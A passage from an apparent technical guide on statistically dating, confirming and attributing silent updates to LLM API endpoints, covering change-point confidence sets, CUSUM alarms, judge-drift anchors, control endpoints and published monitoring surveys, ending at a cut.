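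A short record may not narrow down the date of an update. In the twelve-value series from the earlier sections, the largest permitted contrast is 2.53. Its square, 6.4, is less than 7.35, so the set contains every permitted split.

Elliott and Müller instead test each candidate date by looking for a second change elsewhere in the record, because if the candidate is wrong, the real change is still there to be found. Their confidence sets have accurate coverage even for small shifts, but the sets contained an average of 43 observations in the same simulations, and the method works only for a record with one change.

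When there are several changes, the dates from binary segmentation need correcting before the user puts intervals around them. Two shifts in the same direction can pull the first estimated date towards the later change, according to lecture notes from the University of Washington. Re-estimating each date using only the days between its neighbouring change points removes this skew.

### Intervals for a whole history

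A user with three estimated updates may want all three intervals to be right at once. SMUCE, which Frick, Munk and Sieling (2013) introduced in *Multiscale Change-Point Inference*, provides this. It considers step-shaped histories and checks each one against every stretch of days on which its level stays constant. If the level is $c$ and the stretch has $\ell$ days with an average standardised score of $\bar X$, the history passes when

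$$\sqrt{\ell}\,\left|\bar X-c\right|-\sqrt{2\log\frac{e\,n}{\ell}}\ \le\ q$$

The second term allows for the large number of short stretches, and the threshold $q$ sets the confidence level. SMUCE finds the fewest changes a history can have and still pass every check. The interval for each change then covers every date that change takes in the passing histories with that many changes.

A strict threshold limits false detections but can miss real changes. *Heterogeneous Change Point Inference* (2015) reports that a version of SMUCE missed one of the ten changes in an example with 1,000 observations at the 90% level. That version lets the noise level differ between segments, which is useful if an update makes answers more variable.

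*Narrowest Significance Pursuit* (2020) looks for the shortest stretches of the record that contain a change, with a chosen probability that every reported stretch does, rather than estimating dates. Because this guarantee also covers whether there was a change, the stretches tend to be long. If a search of this kind used the CUSUM contrast with the threshold of 3.95 from the previous section, a stretch centred on a one-standard-deviation shift would need to be about 62 days long for its expected contrast to pass, and one centred on a two-standard-deviation shift would need 16 days. The method isn't guaranteed to find every update.

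### Correcting for the search

Carrington and Fearnhead (2024) point out in *Post-selection inference for quantifying uncertainty in changes in variance* that using the same data to find a split and then test it can make p-values too small. The test therefore has to account for the split having been chosen from the data.

Post-selection tests compare the contrast only with values that would have led the algorithm to make the same choice. In the simplest case, the algorithm examines one split and reports it if the contrast exceeds 3.03. A contrast of 3.2 has an ordinary p-value of 0.0014. But among unchanged records with a contrast above 3.03, 56% also have one above 3.2, so the corrected p-value is 0.56. A contrast of 5 would have a corrected p-value of 0.0002.

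*Testing for a Change in Mean After Changepoint Detection* (Jewell, Fearnhead and Witten, 2019) develops a test of whether the mean changed near a date estimated by binary segmentation or other methods. The test is more powerful than earlier ones because it conditions on less information about the algorithm's choices. It gives a p-value for a change near the estimated date, but no interval for the date itself.

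*Interval Localization for Multiple Change-points with Error Rate Control* (Wei, Bao and colleagues, 2026) separates the search from the test. Any detector can search the odd-numbered days and report intervals. A permutation test then checks each interval on the even-numbered days, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false intervals. Each step has only half the data, so the expected contrast for a one-standard-deviation shift in the middle of 100 days falls from 5 to 3.5. A second version recovers some power by using the evidence from the odd days as weights.

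### Correlation and rare behaviours

| Method | Correlated scores | Rare behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Bai's interval | the width grows with the long-run variance | unreliable if the interval contains only a few events |
| Likelihood-ratio set | the limit of 7.35 grows with the long-run variance | a binomial likelihood can replace the normal one |
| SMUCE | a run of bad days can look like a change unless $q$ allows for it | a binomial version works directly on the counts |
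| Narrowest significance pursuit | the threshold has to allow for runs of bad days | a version for medians may see no change |
| Post-selection p-values | too small if the noise model ignores the correlation | the normal formulas are unreliable for small counts |
| Odd and even days | neighbouring days share errors, so the second half is not an independent check | the test remains valid, but many tied values weaken it |

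When successive days are correlated, the long-run variance replaces $\sigma^2$ in Bai's formula. A correlation of 0.3 widens the interval for a shift of one standard deviation from ±11 to ±20 days. *Two-stage data segmentation permitting multiscale change points, heavy tails and dependence* (2019) proves that its method still achieves the best possible rate with correlated data if the number of changes is finite. Correlation therefore widens the interval without making it depend on the length of the record.

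For a refusal rate that doubles from 2% to 4%, the interval extends about 800 calls on either side of the estimated date. This is four days at 200 calls a day, but 40 weeks at 40 calls a fortnight. *Robust Narrowest Significance Pursuit* (2021) detects changes in the median, so it tolerates extreme scores. It would not help on the slower schedule, because the median number of refusals in a round of 40 calls is one both before and after the change.

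### The date on a CUSUM chart

The last zero before an alarm is the most likely date of the change, given the scores so far and the shift the chart is tuned for, but it is a noisy estimate. With $k=0.5$, the total of an unchanged model is above zero on about 47% of days. If an update arrives on such a day and the total doesn't return to zero before the alarm, the last zero is too early. A few good scores after the update can also reset the total to zero, which makes the estimate too late.

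Early and late errors roughly balance when the shift is $2k$, the size the chart is designed to detect. When the shift is two standard deviations on the same chart, the running total rarely returns to zero after the update, so nearly half the estimated dates are too early and fewer than one in ten are too late. The user can correct this imbalance by re-estimating the date with a method that also estimates the size of the shift.

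Estimating the shift as soon as an alarm sounds also tends to overstate it, because a run of unusually bad scores makes an alarm more likely. In the twelve-value series, the estimate is 1.65 instead of 1.3, which narrows Bai's interval from ±6.5 observations to ±4. Waiting a fixed two or three weeks after the alarm before dating the change reduces this bias and provides more scores from the new model.

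The alarm may also be false, in which case every date before it is wrong. Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, prove that if a chart has a finite ARL, no set of dates up to the alarm can contain the true date with 95% probability in all cases. They aim for 95% coverage among alarms that come after the change. If the user knows both distributions, their method keeps a candidate date when its log-likelihood is less than

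$$\log\frac{2}{\alpha\,r}$$

below that of the best date. Here $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $r$ is the probability that the chart would have reached the candidate date without a false alarm. For an early change $r$ is close to 1 and the limit is 3.69, almost exactly half of Eo and Morley's 7.35, which applies to twice the log-likelihood.

On the twelve-value series, with the shift set to one standard deviation, the method rules out only a change after observation 10 or 11. The set of possible dates is wider when a change comes late. With an average run length of 938 days, a change two years after the start raises the limit by 0.78, which adds a day or two to each side of the set.

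This method works with any detector, and a more general version doesn't require the user to know the new distribution. The general version assumes independent scores, but a version that sets its limits by simulation allows for correlation of a known form. In Saha and Ramdas's experiments, two earlier methods designed for CUSUM charts covered the true date too rarely.

### Gradual rollouts

A provider may move traffic to a new version over several weeks, so the update has no single date. A method that assumes one sudden change tends to date the update near the middle of that period, with a large error. For a sudden shift of one standard deviation, a date five days off lowers the expected log-likelihood by 2.5. For a shift of the same size spread evenly over 20 days, a date five days from the midpoint lowers it by only about 0.6. Segmentation may also report one gradual update as several small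 ones.

It is safer to claim only that the level changed between two periods. *Multiscale Change-point Segmentation* (2017) shows how to support such claims with SMUCE's confidence statements when the true series isn't made of steps. The user can say, with a chosen confidence, that the mean rose or fell somewhere within a stretch of days, without claiming that it jumped.

Individual answers can date an update more precisely than daily averages if the new version has a recognisable feature, such as a new refusal phrase. The rollout began no later than the first answer with that feature. It may have begun well before then, because few requests reach the new version early in a rollout.

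### Sharpening a date

Once an update has happened, only the monitor's data and other records of the update can help narrow down its date.

A user who has stored the answers can choose a better score afterwards. In the earlier example of an update that shifts five of the 200 prompts by one standard deviation each, averaging only those five narrows the interval from ±88 days to about ±2. To avoid choosing prompts that merely fit the noise, the user can select the prompts using days well before and well after the suspected date, then date the change using only the days in between.

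Using several endpoints that change together also narrows the interval, because their squared shifts add up if their noise is independent. Four endpoints that each shift by one standard deviation give an interval of about ±3 days, instead of ±11 for one endpoint. In Bai's 2010 simulations, each series had 100 observations and a random shift of at most one standard deviation. With one series, the nominal 95% interval had a median length of 39 observations and covered the true date only 72% of the time. With ten series, the median length fell to 7 observations and coverage rose to 93%. Endpoints on the same overloaded servers would help less because they share errors. If the endpoints changed on different days, the estimated common date is roughly the average of those days.

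Some APIs also return an identifier for the software configuration that produced an answer, such as OpenAI's `system_fingerprint`, introduced in 2023. If the identifier changed only twice within the interval, and the user has reason to believe that one of those changes was the update, the user only needs the scores to choose between two dates. With a known shift of one standard deviation and dates ten days apart, that choice would be right about 94% of the time. But a provider can change either the identifier or the answers without changing the other, so a match in time doesn't prove that the two changes are connected.

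## Checking an alarm and finding its cause

An alarm on a CUSUM chart doesn't prove that the provider has updated the endpoint. Chance, an error in the baseline or a change in the monitor can also cause one. A user can check these explanations in order:

1. Confirm the shift on fresh data, with a test whose size the user fixes in advance.
2. Check whether the monitor's own prompts, settings or grader have changed.
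3. Compare the endpoint with control endpoints.
4. Look for a cause.
5. Restart the chart, with a new baseline if the endpoint has really changed.

### Why the alarm can't confirm itself

An obvious check is to take the scores since the chart last stood at zero and test whether their mean differs from the baseline mean. But every alarm passes this test. If the alarm comes $m$ days after the last zero, those $m$ scores add up to at least $h+km$, so their z-statistic is at least

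$$\frac{h+km}{\sqrt m}\ \ge\ 2\sqrt{hk}$$

With $k=0.5$ and $h=5$, the minimum is 3.16, and the one-sided p-value is never above 0.0008, even when the alarm is false.

*Inference conditional on selection* (2026) calls this double dipping, which means using the same data to choose a question and to answer it. The post-selection tests described earlier correct for this in finished records. On a live endpoint, collecting new data is simpler.

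### A fixed-size test on fresh data

The user chooses the error rate and the number of rounds before collecting anything. To detect a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations 90% of the time with a one-sided 5% test, the number of daily rounds must be at least

$$n=\frac{(1.645+1.282)^2}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{8.6}{\delta^2}$$

The test needs nine days of data to detect a shift of one standard deviation and 35 days to detect a shift of half a standard deviation. The user tests only once, at the end of that period, because adding days until the result becomes significant would bring back the false alarms caused by repeated testing.

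A confirmed alarm is much more likely to reflect a real update. Suppose an endpoint has one detectable update a year. The chart in the running example also raises about 0.39 false alarms a year, so 28% of its alarms are false. Among alarms that pass the nine-day test, only about 2% are false.

That calculation assumes the baseline is accurate, and collecting more fresh data doesn't correct an error in it. If the mean of a ten-day baseline is one standard error too high, the nine-day test wrongly confirms a change in an unchanged endpoint 24% of the time instead of 5%. Baseline errors like this are also common when an alarm has gone off, because they can trigger alarms. The user can avoid the problem by leaving some baseline days out of the chart and comparing the fresh scores with those days. With 20 reserved days, the test needs 15 fresh days instead of nine.

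Model Equality Testing can be used to confirm an alarm by testing whole answers, but a negative result is only weak evidence that the model is unchanged. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the test's error rates on six endpoints they had set up themselves, three of which served a different model from the one named. The test wrongly flagged an endpoint that served the named model in 4.67% of decisions and missed a substitution in 18.67%.

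Data collected after an alarm can't confirm a fault that the provider has already fixed. A user who expects short faults can chart the answers to half of the prompts and reserve the answers to the other half, which cover the same days, to check any alarm. This guards against chance variation in individual answers, but not against a bad day on the provider's servers, which affects both halves.

### Testing the grader with fixed answers

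*Who Drifted* describes a way to tell whether an update was to the endpoint or to a language model that grades its answers. A cheap model scores every answer from a product, and a stronger model, the judge, scores a sample of them. An e-process (a running measure of evidence) raises an alarm if quality falls.

The method adds an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers that people have already rated. After every few ordinary answers, the current judge re-scores one anchor chosen at random. Let $\tilde u$ be the judge's score and $u$ the human rating, both between 0 and 1. The rescaled gap is

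$$g=\frac{\tilde u-u+1}{2}$$

For example, if the judge scores an answer 0.5 and people rated it 0.75, the gap $g$ is 0.375. The baseline $g_0$ is the average gap over all anchors before monitoring starts. A second e-process multiplies its total by $1+\lambda(g_0-g)$ after each anchor, so the total tends to grow if the judge has become harsher. A matching e-process has a total that tends to grow if the judge has become more lenient. With five rated qualities and a 10% limit on false alarms, the anchor check raises an alarm when any total reaches 100.

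The product can change without affecting the anchors, so only a change in the judge should move the gap. But a harsher judge also lowers the product's scores, and the alarm for the product may come first. The method therefore uses a guard window of $W$ answers:

- if the anchors raise an alarm before the product alarm, or at most $W$ answers after it, the method blames the judge;
- if the product alarm comes alone, or the anchors follow more than $W$ answers later, it blames the product.

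If both the product and the judge have changed, the intended verdict is still "judge", because scores from a changed judge can't show whether the product got worse.

### How well the anchors worked

The experiments used two datasets, one of chatbot answers and one of summaries. Each simulated stream had 1,200 answers, and any change came after the first 300. The judge re-scored one of 200 anchors after every five answers. In one test, the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced the original judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and scored slightly more leniently. In another, the original judge received a stricter prompt, with an instruction to choose the lower score when in doubt. Half of the runs with this prompt also contained a real fall in quality.

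| Change to the judge | Verdict | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| | product | 0 | 0 |
| Stricter prompt, $W=50$ | judge | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| | product | 29 | 5 |
| Stricter prompt, $W=300$ | judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| | product | 10 | 0 |

The 60 detections probably include two false alarms that came before the change. The anchors also raised false alarms on two of the 60 unchanged streams. A separate comparison on the same anchor stream gives a detection rate of 97%. Detection took a median of 498 answers, or about 100 re-scored anchors. The method detected only 7% of the version changes with 50 anchors and one re-scoring per 20 answers.

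Two older methods did worse on the same anchor scores. The rolling z-test raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams of chatbot answers and 67% of unchanged streams of summaries. In 16 of its 60 runs on chatbot answers, it raised an alarm before the change. A Page-Hinkley detector, with thresholds calibrated on 60 other unchanged streams, kept false alarms to 8%, but it detected the new judge version only 8% of the time on chatbot answers and 40% of the time on summaries.

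### What the guarantee covers

The absence of wrong verdicts for the new judge version is weak evidence that the method attributes changes correctly. That version gave higher scores, and the product alarm responds only to lower ones, so the method could hardly have attributed the change to the product, as the paper acknowledges. The stricter prompt is a better test of attribution.

The proof shows that if the judge hasn't changed, the chance that the method ever names it as the cause is at most 10%. The paper's conclusion gives a similar limit for attributing a judge change to the product, but that limit doesn't follow from the proof. Whether this error occurs depends on which alarm comes first. With too few anchors, the method attributed 48 of 60 simulated judge changes to the product.

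The guarantee also assumes that an unchanged judge has the same expected gap at every step, whatever happened before. This was true in the experiments because the simulations replayed stored scores. The changes in those scores came from deliberately switching the model or the prompt, so neither was an actual silent update. On a live API, the judge's scores fluctuate and the user has to estimate the baseline gap. If repeated scores of the same answer had a standard deviation of 0.1, one pass over 200 anchors would estimate the average with a standard error of about 0.007. That is small compared with the version change, which shifted most scores by 0.02 to 0.07, but the proof doesn't account for it. Server load that affects many scores at once would violate the assumption more seriously.

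The human ratings matter only if people's standards stay the same, and detection doesn't strictly need them. These ratings are fixed, so they cancel out when the method compares the current average gap with the baseline. A user can subtract the judge's earlier scores instead. Human ratings do show whether the new judge agrees with people better or worse than the old one.

The running example avoids this problem if software checks the answers against a fixed key. Even then, the user should run the current version of that software on stored baseline answers to check whether it reproduces the recorded scores.

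### Comparing control endpoints

Once the monitor itself is in the clear, control series can narrow down where the change happened.

| What shifted | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| Every endpoint, including a self-hosted model | the monitor |
| Several models from one provider | that provider's servers, filters or routing |
| One open-weight model at several providers | shared serving software, or new weights from the developer |
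| One model at one provider | that provider's version of the model |
| Results through an app or reseller, but not through the official API | the app or reseller |

A control that stays level is informative only if there is enough data to detect a shift in it. Testing the difference between the monitored series and the control requires about 18 days of data instead of nine to detect a shift of one standard deviation, if the noise in the two series is independent and equally large. Subtracting the control reduces the noise only if the correlation between the two series is above 0.5.

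The decline in Claude Code in spring 2026 shows why the last row of the table matters. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced complaints to three changes in Claude Code, its Agent SDK and the Cowork app:

- On 4 March, it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that affected sessions left idle for over an hour. The software was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, but it did so on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful. A fix came on 10 April.
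- On 16 April, it told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100. It withdrew this instruction on 20 April after one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

The changes did not affect the API, so results from probes sent directly to it should have stayed level. The same probes sent through Claude Code would have shown up to six change points in seven weeks. Anthropic says the overlapping changes looked like broad, inconsistent degradation because each one affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule. Its evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first.

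Even probes sent through Claude Code could have missed all three. A monitor that starts a new conversation for every prompt would never trigger the idle-session bug, and one that sets the reasoning effort itself would not detect a change to the default. If the 3% drop were a drop of three percentage points in the running example, the chart would need about nine days to detect it, but the instruction was in place for only four.

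### Looking for a cause

The provider's announcements are the easiest place to start. OpenAI's *Changelog*, for example, states that the name `gpt-5.6` routes requests to `gpt-5.6-sol`. The user should compare such entries with the range of plausible dates for the change, not only the best estimate. When the size of the shift is unknown, the method of Saha and Ramdas allows an error rate $\alpha$ for the date and $\beta$ for the new level, so setting both to 2.5% keeps coverage at 95% or more.

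OpenAI's *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* recommends using `system_fingerprint`, a software identifier, to monitor changes in the backend. But in *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a developer reports that four requests to one GPT-3.5 model returned two different fingerprints, so a new fingerprint may only mean that a request reached another group of servers. Comparing scores separately for each fingerprint is more informative. If scores have fallen only for answers with a new fingerprint, the new configuration is a plausible cause.

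An outsider can also vary one factor at a time, such as the reasoning effort, the account or the client software. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Codex team did this internally after complaints about its coding tool. The team tested each type of hardware, every client version from 0.40 onwards and two months of prompt changes. It found that some older hardware performed slightly worse and that a sampling bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions, but it found no single large cause. A search can therefore end with several small causes, some of which an outsider could not have isolated.

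Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, warn that a change in behaviour may be ordinary randomness. In their own study, code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, which they took as a sign of a silent infrastructure change. But they had 25 prompts and saw results vary between identical runs. If each prompt passed 90% of the time, running each one once on each day would produce about two such reversals by chance.

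### Two batches of eight runs

A more dramatic claim comes from Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*. In this experiment, an agent chose among 11 prompting strategies, and GPT-4o judged the resulting answers. Strategies that won gained weight. Liu then measured how far habits learned on one type of task, A, carried over to another, B:

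$$\gamma=\frac{\lVert w_{A\to B}-w_B\rVert}{\lVert w_B\rVert}$$

Here $w_B$ denotes the weights after training on B alone, and $w_{A\to B}$ the weights after training on A and then B. In May 2026, $\gamma$ averaged 1.18 over eight runs that went from text tasks to visual ones. In June, it was exactly zero in all eight runs, in both directions. The May and June runs both used the dated snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, and Liu concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation.

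A permutation test gave a p-value below 0.0001, so chance variation between individual runs is very unlikely to explain the gap. But the eight runs in a batch shared the same period, software and access route, and a problem with any of these could have affected all eight runs. As evidence about what changed between the months, each batch therefore counts as one observation rather than eight.

The exact zeros are suspicious. The agent picks strategies at random, so two separate training runs should almost never end with identical weights. If the judge's replies were missing or unreadable, the weights could have stayed at their equal starting values, which would give exactly zero every time. In a separate calibration test, Liu treated a GPT-4o result with perfectly equal weights and zero accuracy as a data artefact and excluded it.

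The access route is another possible cause. Both batches went through a third-party proxy, api2d, rather than OpenAI's own API. Zhang and colleagues audited 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers and found that 11 failed a test of the model's identity. One endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini gave answers that matched Qwen2.5-7B, a cheaper open-weight model. The partly masked names of the three resellers don't match api2d, so the audit shows only that such substitutions can happen.

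A later result also counts against a lasting update. On 27 June, Liu repeated the experiment through another intermediary, DMXAPI, and the effect reappeared in all ten runs. If an update to the snapshot had removed the effect, then either OpenAI reversed the update or the two intermediaries served different versions. The paper calls one DMXAPI run an official API replication, but its limitations section says nobody attempted such a replication.

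Two time points can show that results differed under the conditions of each batch. They can't show when the change happened, whether it was sudden or whether the model caused it. Several controls would separate the explanations:

- The raw replies and final weights from June would reveal failed calls. Equal weights of 1/11 would point to a fault in the experiment.
- Sending the same requests through the proxy and the official API on the same day would test the access route.
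- Asking the current judge to repeat stored comparisons from May would test the judge alone. The agent's answers came from another API model, DeepSeek-chat, which could also have changed.
- Repeating the batches every week through the official API would show how much they normally vary, and whether a shift lasts.

Zhang and colleagues recommend archiving raw responses with details such as response times and token counts. They also suggest sending a few identity probes every day or every few thousand requests during a study. With these records, Liu could have checked several of these explanations afterwards without running anything new.

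### Restarting the chart

If the fresh data don't confirm the shift, the user restarts CUSUM by resetting its total to zero and keeps the old baseline. Several unconfirmed alarms suggest a faulty threshold or baseline. With an average run length (ARL) of 938 days between false alarms, the chance of three or more in a year is below 1%.

If the grader has changed, the user can re-score the stored baseline answers with the new grader and calculate a new mean and standard deviation, without any new calls to the endpoint. In *Who Drifted*, the anchors likewise need a new baseline gap before the product alarm is trustworthy again.

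After a confirmed update, the old baseline no longer describes the endpoint. The new baseline should leave out the days just before the alarm, which tend to be unusually bad. The confirmation days are much safer to include. For a shift of one standard deviation, counting only tests that confirm the update makes the nine-day average about 0.06 standard deviations worse than the true mean, well below the average's standard error of 0.33.

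Monitoring is weak during this period because a short baseline needs a much higher threshold. The user can recalculate the threshold as the baseline grows, or use a self-starting chart. The old baseline is also worth keeping, because providers sometimes reverse their changes. If the scores return to their old level and a fixed-size test finds no difference large enough to matter, the user can go back to the longer baseline and its lower threshold.

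## What monitors of live endpoints have reported

Few monitors of live endpoints have published both their alarm rule and their results. Chauvin and colleagues ran the largest survey, using the logprob test described earlier. Two websites, AI Stupid Level and MarginLab, track task scores instead.

### The survey of 189 endpoints

For more than four months in 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent the prompt "x" every hour to 189 endpoints at ten providers. They tracked some endpoints for only part of that time, so the total is 42.8 endpoint-years. Their alarm rule works as follows:

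1. Every hour, compare the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them, using the statistic $S$, the average absolute difference between the tokens' logprobs.
2. Calculate the running mean and standard deviation of $S$ over 100 hourly values.
3. Report a change if $S$ is at least 12 standard deviations above the running mean and also above 1.0.

The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint-year.

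| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years | Changes per year | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 13.0 | 0.8 | 71 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 14 |
| Nebius | 7 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 36 |
| Lambda | 6 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 18 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 4 |
| xAI | 1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 14 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1 |

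Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be more stable because the weights are public. Most of the endpoints served such models, so rates per endpoint are more informative than the count. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had 0.27 changes per endpoint-year, and the other seven providers had 1.08. OpenAI's endpoints had no changes, but would have had about six at the average rate. However, one change to shared servers can affect many endpoints, so the rates for single providers are less certain than the number of endpoints suggests.

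Two of the 37 alarms were counted twice, because they appeared on both the free and paid versions of Mistral models. At least one alarm probably reflected a superficial change. On a Chutes endpoint, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens.

### Why the threshold was so high

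Twelve standard deviations is an unusually high threshold. The survey made about 375,000 hourly comparisons. If the values of $S$ were independent and normally distributed with a known standard deviation, a threshold of five standard deviations would produce, on average, about 0.1 false alarms in the whole survey.

Chauvin and colleagues chose the relative threshold to avoid false alarms on endpoints with very variable logprobs, and the absolute one to filter out small shifts. The overlap between comparisons is another reason for caution, because each value of $S$ uses 48 hours of responses and shares 47 of them with the next value. The 100 values used to compute the running standard deviation cover only about six days, which is enough for three non-overlapping 48-hour periods. When a standard deviation is estimated from just three independent normal values, a new value lies at least 12 estimated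 standard deviations above their mean about once in 200 tries. Six days also don't include a full weekly cycle, so a change in load on Monday morning can look new.

This caution makes the survey much less sensitive than the laboratory tests of the same statistic. An $S$ of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The single step of fine-tuning that logprob tracking could detect in the TinyChange benchmark would almost certainly not have reached that threshold. A six-hour fault fills only a quarter of a 24-hour window, so it would need an average shift of 4.0 to bring $S$ to 1.0. A shift of 1.0 that a provider rolled out evenly over two weeks would move $S$ by only about 0.07, because the rule doesn't accumulate evidence beyond two days. Chauvin and colleagues suggest trying CUSUM charts, which accumulate evidence over longer periods.

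### What the missing ground truth leaves unknown

Chauvin and colleagues asked several providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed any of the changes.

Even so, the survey puts an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. If all 37 alarms were false, the rule would have raised only one per 1.16 endpoint-years, or about one every 420 days on each endpoint. The true rate is probably lower, since some time series show abrupt, lasting shifts that are hard to explain by noise. On one Crusoe endpoint, a different token became the most likely answer after the shift.

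The number of missed changes has no such limit. An endpoint without an alarm may have had no updates, or several that were too small, gradual or brief to trigger one. The figure of 0.86 changes a year is therefore the rate of large, abrupt shifts in the first token after "x", not of all endpoint updates. Running the same alarm rule on self-hosted models, some unchanged and some altered on known dates, would help measure the rates of false alarms and missed changes.

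### AI Stupid Level's detectors

AI Stupid Level has tested models through their providers' APIs since 8 August 2025, and was testing 28 in late 2026. According to its *How we test AI models and detect drift*, it runs seven coding tasks every four hours, with seven attempts at each. It tests reasoning and tool use once a day. Software grades the answers, mostly by running the code, so there is no judge model that could change.

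Each model has a separate Page-Hinkley detector for each set of tests, which compares the day's median score, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the running mean. The detector subtracts a tolerance $\delta$ of 0.01 from each day's shortfall and adds up the results. The alarm threshold $\lambda$ for this total is 0.30 for coding and reasoning. For tool use, which is noisier, the threshold is 0.50, and the total has to stay above it for three daily runs in a row. A detector needs ten daily results before it can raise an alarm, and it starts again whenever the tests change.

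AI Stupid Level measured its detector's errors by running the production code on simulated series, 400 times for each combination of noise level and drop size. The table shows how often the detector found a drop within 30 days, and the median delay.

| Day-to-day standard deviation | 3-point drop | 5-point drop | 10-point drop | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 91%, 18 days | 100%, 8 days | 100%, 3 days | none in 44,000 days |
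| 3 points | 88%, 15 days | 100%, 7 days | 100%, 3 days | one per 4,400 days |
| 5 points | 84%, 11 days | 98%, 5 days | 99%, 2 days | one per 180 days |

These results agree well with theory. When the noise is 5 points, $\delta$ and $\lambda$ correspond to a CUSUM chart with $k=0.2$ and $h=6$, for which Siegmund's formula gives an ARL of about 170 days. When the noise is 3 points, $\delta$ and $\lambda$ correspond to $k=0.33$ and $h=10$, and the formula gives a delay of about 16 days for a 3-point drop.

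The table also shows how strongly the false-alarm rate depends on the noise. In September 2026, the day-to-day spread in tool-use scores ranged from 2.1 to 7.2 points across models. AI Stupid Level estimated that the ordinary rule would raise about two false alarms a month across all the models it monitors, and the stricter rule about one every three to four months. But the stricter rule catches a 3-point decline within 30 days less than half the time.

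AI Stupid Level describes the simulated series as stationary but doesn't state whether successive days were correlated. With noise of 3 points, a correlation of 0.3 between successive days would lower the ARL from about 7,700 days to about 420, according to the approximation used earlier for correlated scores.

Hourly scores from live endpoints seem to share errors within a day. AI Stupid Level's *Public Benchmark Methodology* (2026) analysed 31,352 hourly scores from 49 models and found a standard deviation of 2.8 points within a day and 8.4 points between daily medians. If the hourly scores were independent, the daily medians would vary less than single scores, but they varied three times as much. Changes to the models and the tests probably account for part of the difference.

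### The hourly canary

A separate detector, the canary, looks for sudden collapses. Every hour it gives each model two fixed programming tasks, with two attempts at each. It then compares the last 6 hours and the last 24 hours with the preceding week, using Welch's t-test:

$$t=\frac{\bar x_{\text{week}}-\bar x_{\text{recent}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{week}}^2/n_{\text{week}}+s_{\text{recent}}^2/n_{\text{recent}}}}$$

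Here $s^2$ is the variance of the scores in each period and $n$ is the number of scores. The canary raises an alarm if the p-value is below 0.01 and the score has fallen by at least 12 points.

Two tests an hour add up to 17,520 a year for each model, and at the 1% level about 175 of these would be significant by chance. These false positives would come in clusters because the windows overlap, and the 12-point minimum should remove many of them. The 1% level applies to a single test, so it isn't the chance of a false alarm over any useful period. The simulation above doesn't estimate that chance for these tests either, because it covers only the Page-Hinkley detectors.

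AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* reports a replay in which the canary detected an artificial drop from 100 to 50 points in all 22 trials, with a median delay of four hours. With only 22 trials, the true detection rate could be as low as 87%, at 95% confidence. A drop this large is also easy to detect.

### Retractions and recent alarms

The earlier version of the canary cut answers off at 500 tokens and raised an alarm whenever the 24-hour average fell by 10%, without a significance test. In September 2026, AI Stupid Level retracted all 446 incidents that this rule had produced, along with 46 provider-wide incidents from a series that mixed tests with different scales. The site says the 492 retracted incidents remain on record with a flag. The mixed series also produced 1,145 of the 1,635 change points and incidents that the site still counts, so the site's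 history before 13 September 2026 is poor evidence about the models.

A better-documented period in *Public Benchmark Methodology* covers 73 days in 2026. Over 1,332 model-days with an active detector, there were seven uncorroborated alarms, or one per 190 model-days (95% interval about one per 90 to one per 470). AI Stupid Level rightly declines to call this a false-alarm rate, since some alarms may have had a real but undisclosed cause. The site also recorded four changes of serving version in this period and linked none to a decline, so the data can't show how many real declines the detectors would catch.

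On 8 November 2026, all 75 detectors were active and the site reported that none had fired, but the record is short. According to AI Stupid Level's *Claude Opus 5*, that model's detectors had 50 to 52 days of history on the current tests on 13 November. If the other models had similar histories, the 75 detectors had been active for about 2,700 detector-days in total. Zero alarms in that time is still compatible with a false alarm rate of one per 900 detector-days, or one every 12 days across the site.

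Some warnings on the site come from a separate hourly check, which compares the last 3, 5 and 10 coding runs with the same number of runs before them, using a rank test at the 5% level or a comparison of intervals. An exact two-sided rank test on three runs against three cannot give a p-value below 0.1, so it cannot reach the 5% level. AI Stupid Level keeps the change points from this check for its own investigations, because a model that alternates between passing and failing one task can produce them.

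Users can also ask for an email when a model's coding score is five points below its level a week earlier. The site uses a standard error of 2 points for coding scores when it has too few runs. If each score has that standard error, an unchanged model would meet the email condition in about 4% of comparisons.

The operator of AI Stupid Level also sells a service that routes each request to a suitable model and avoids models with an active alarm. This gives the company a commercial interest in showing that models change, and it advertises the service with the line "Models change overnight. Your router should know." It says it takes no money from model providers, and its retractions went against its commercial interest. However, it keeps its tasks private, so outsiders can't fully reproduce its scores.

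### MarginLab's Claude Code tracker

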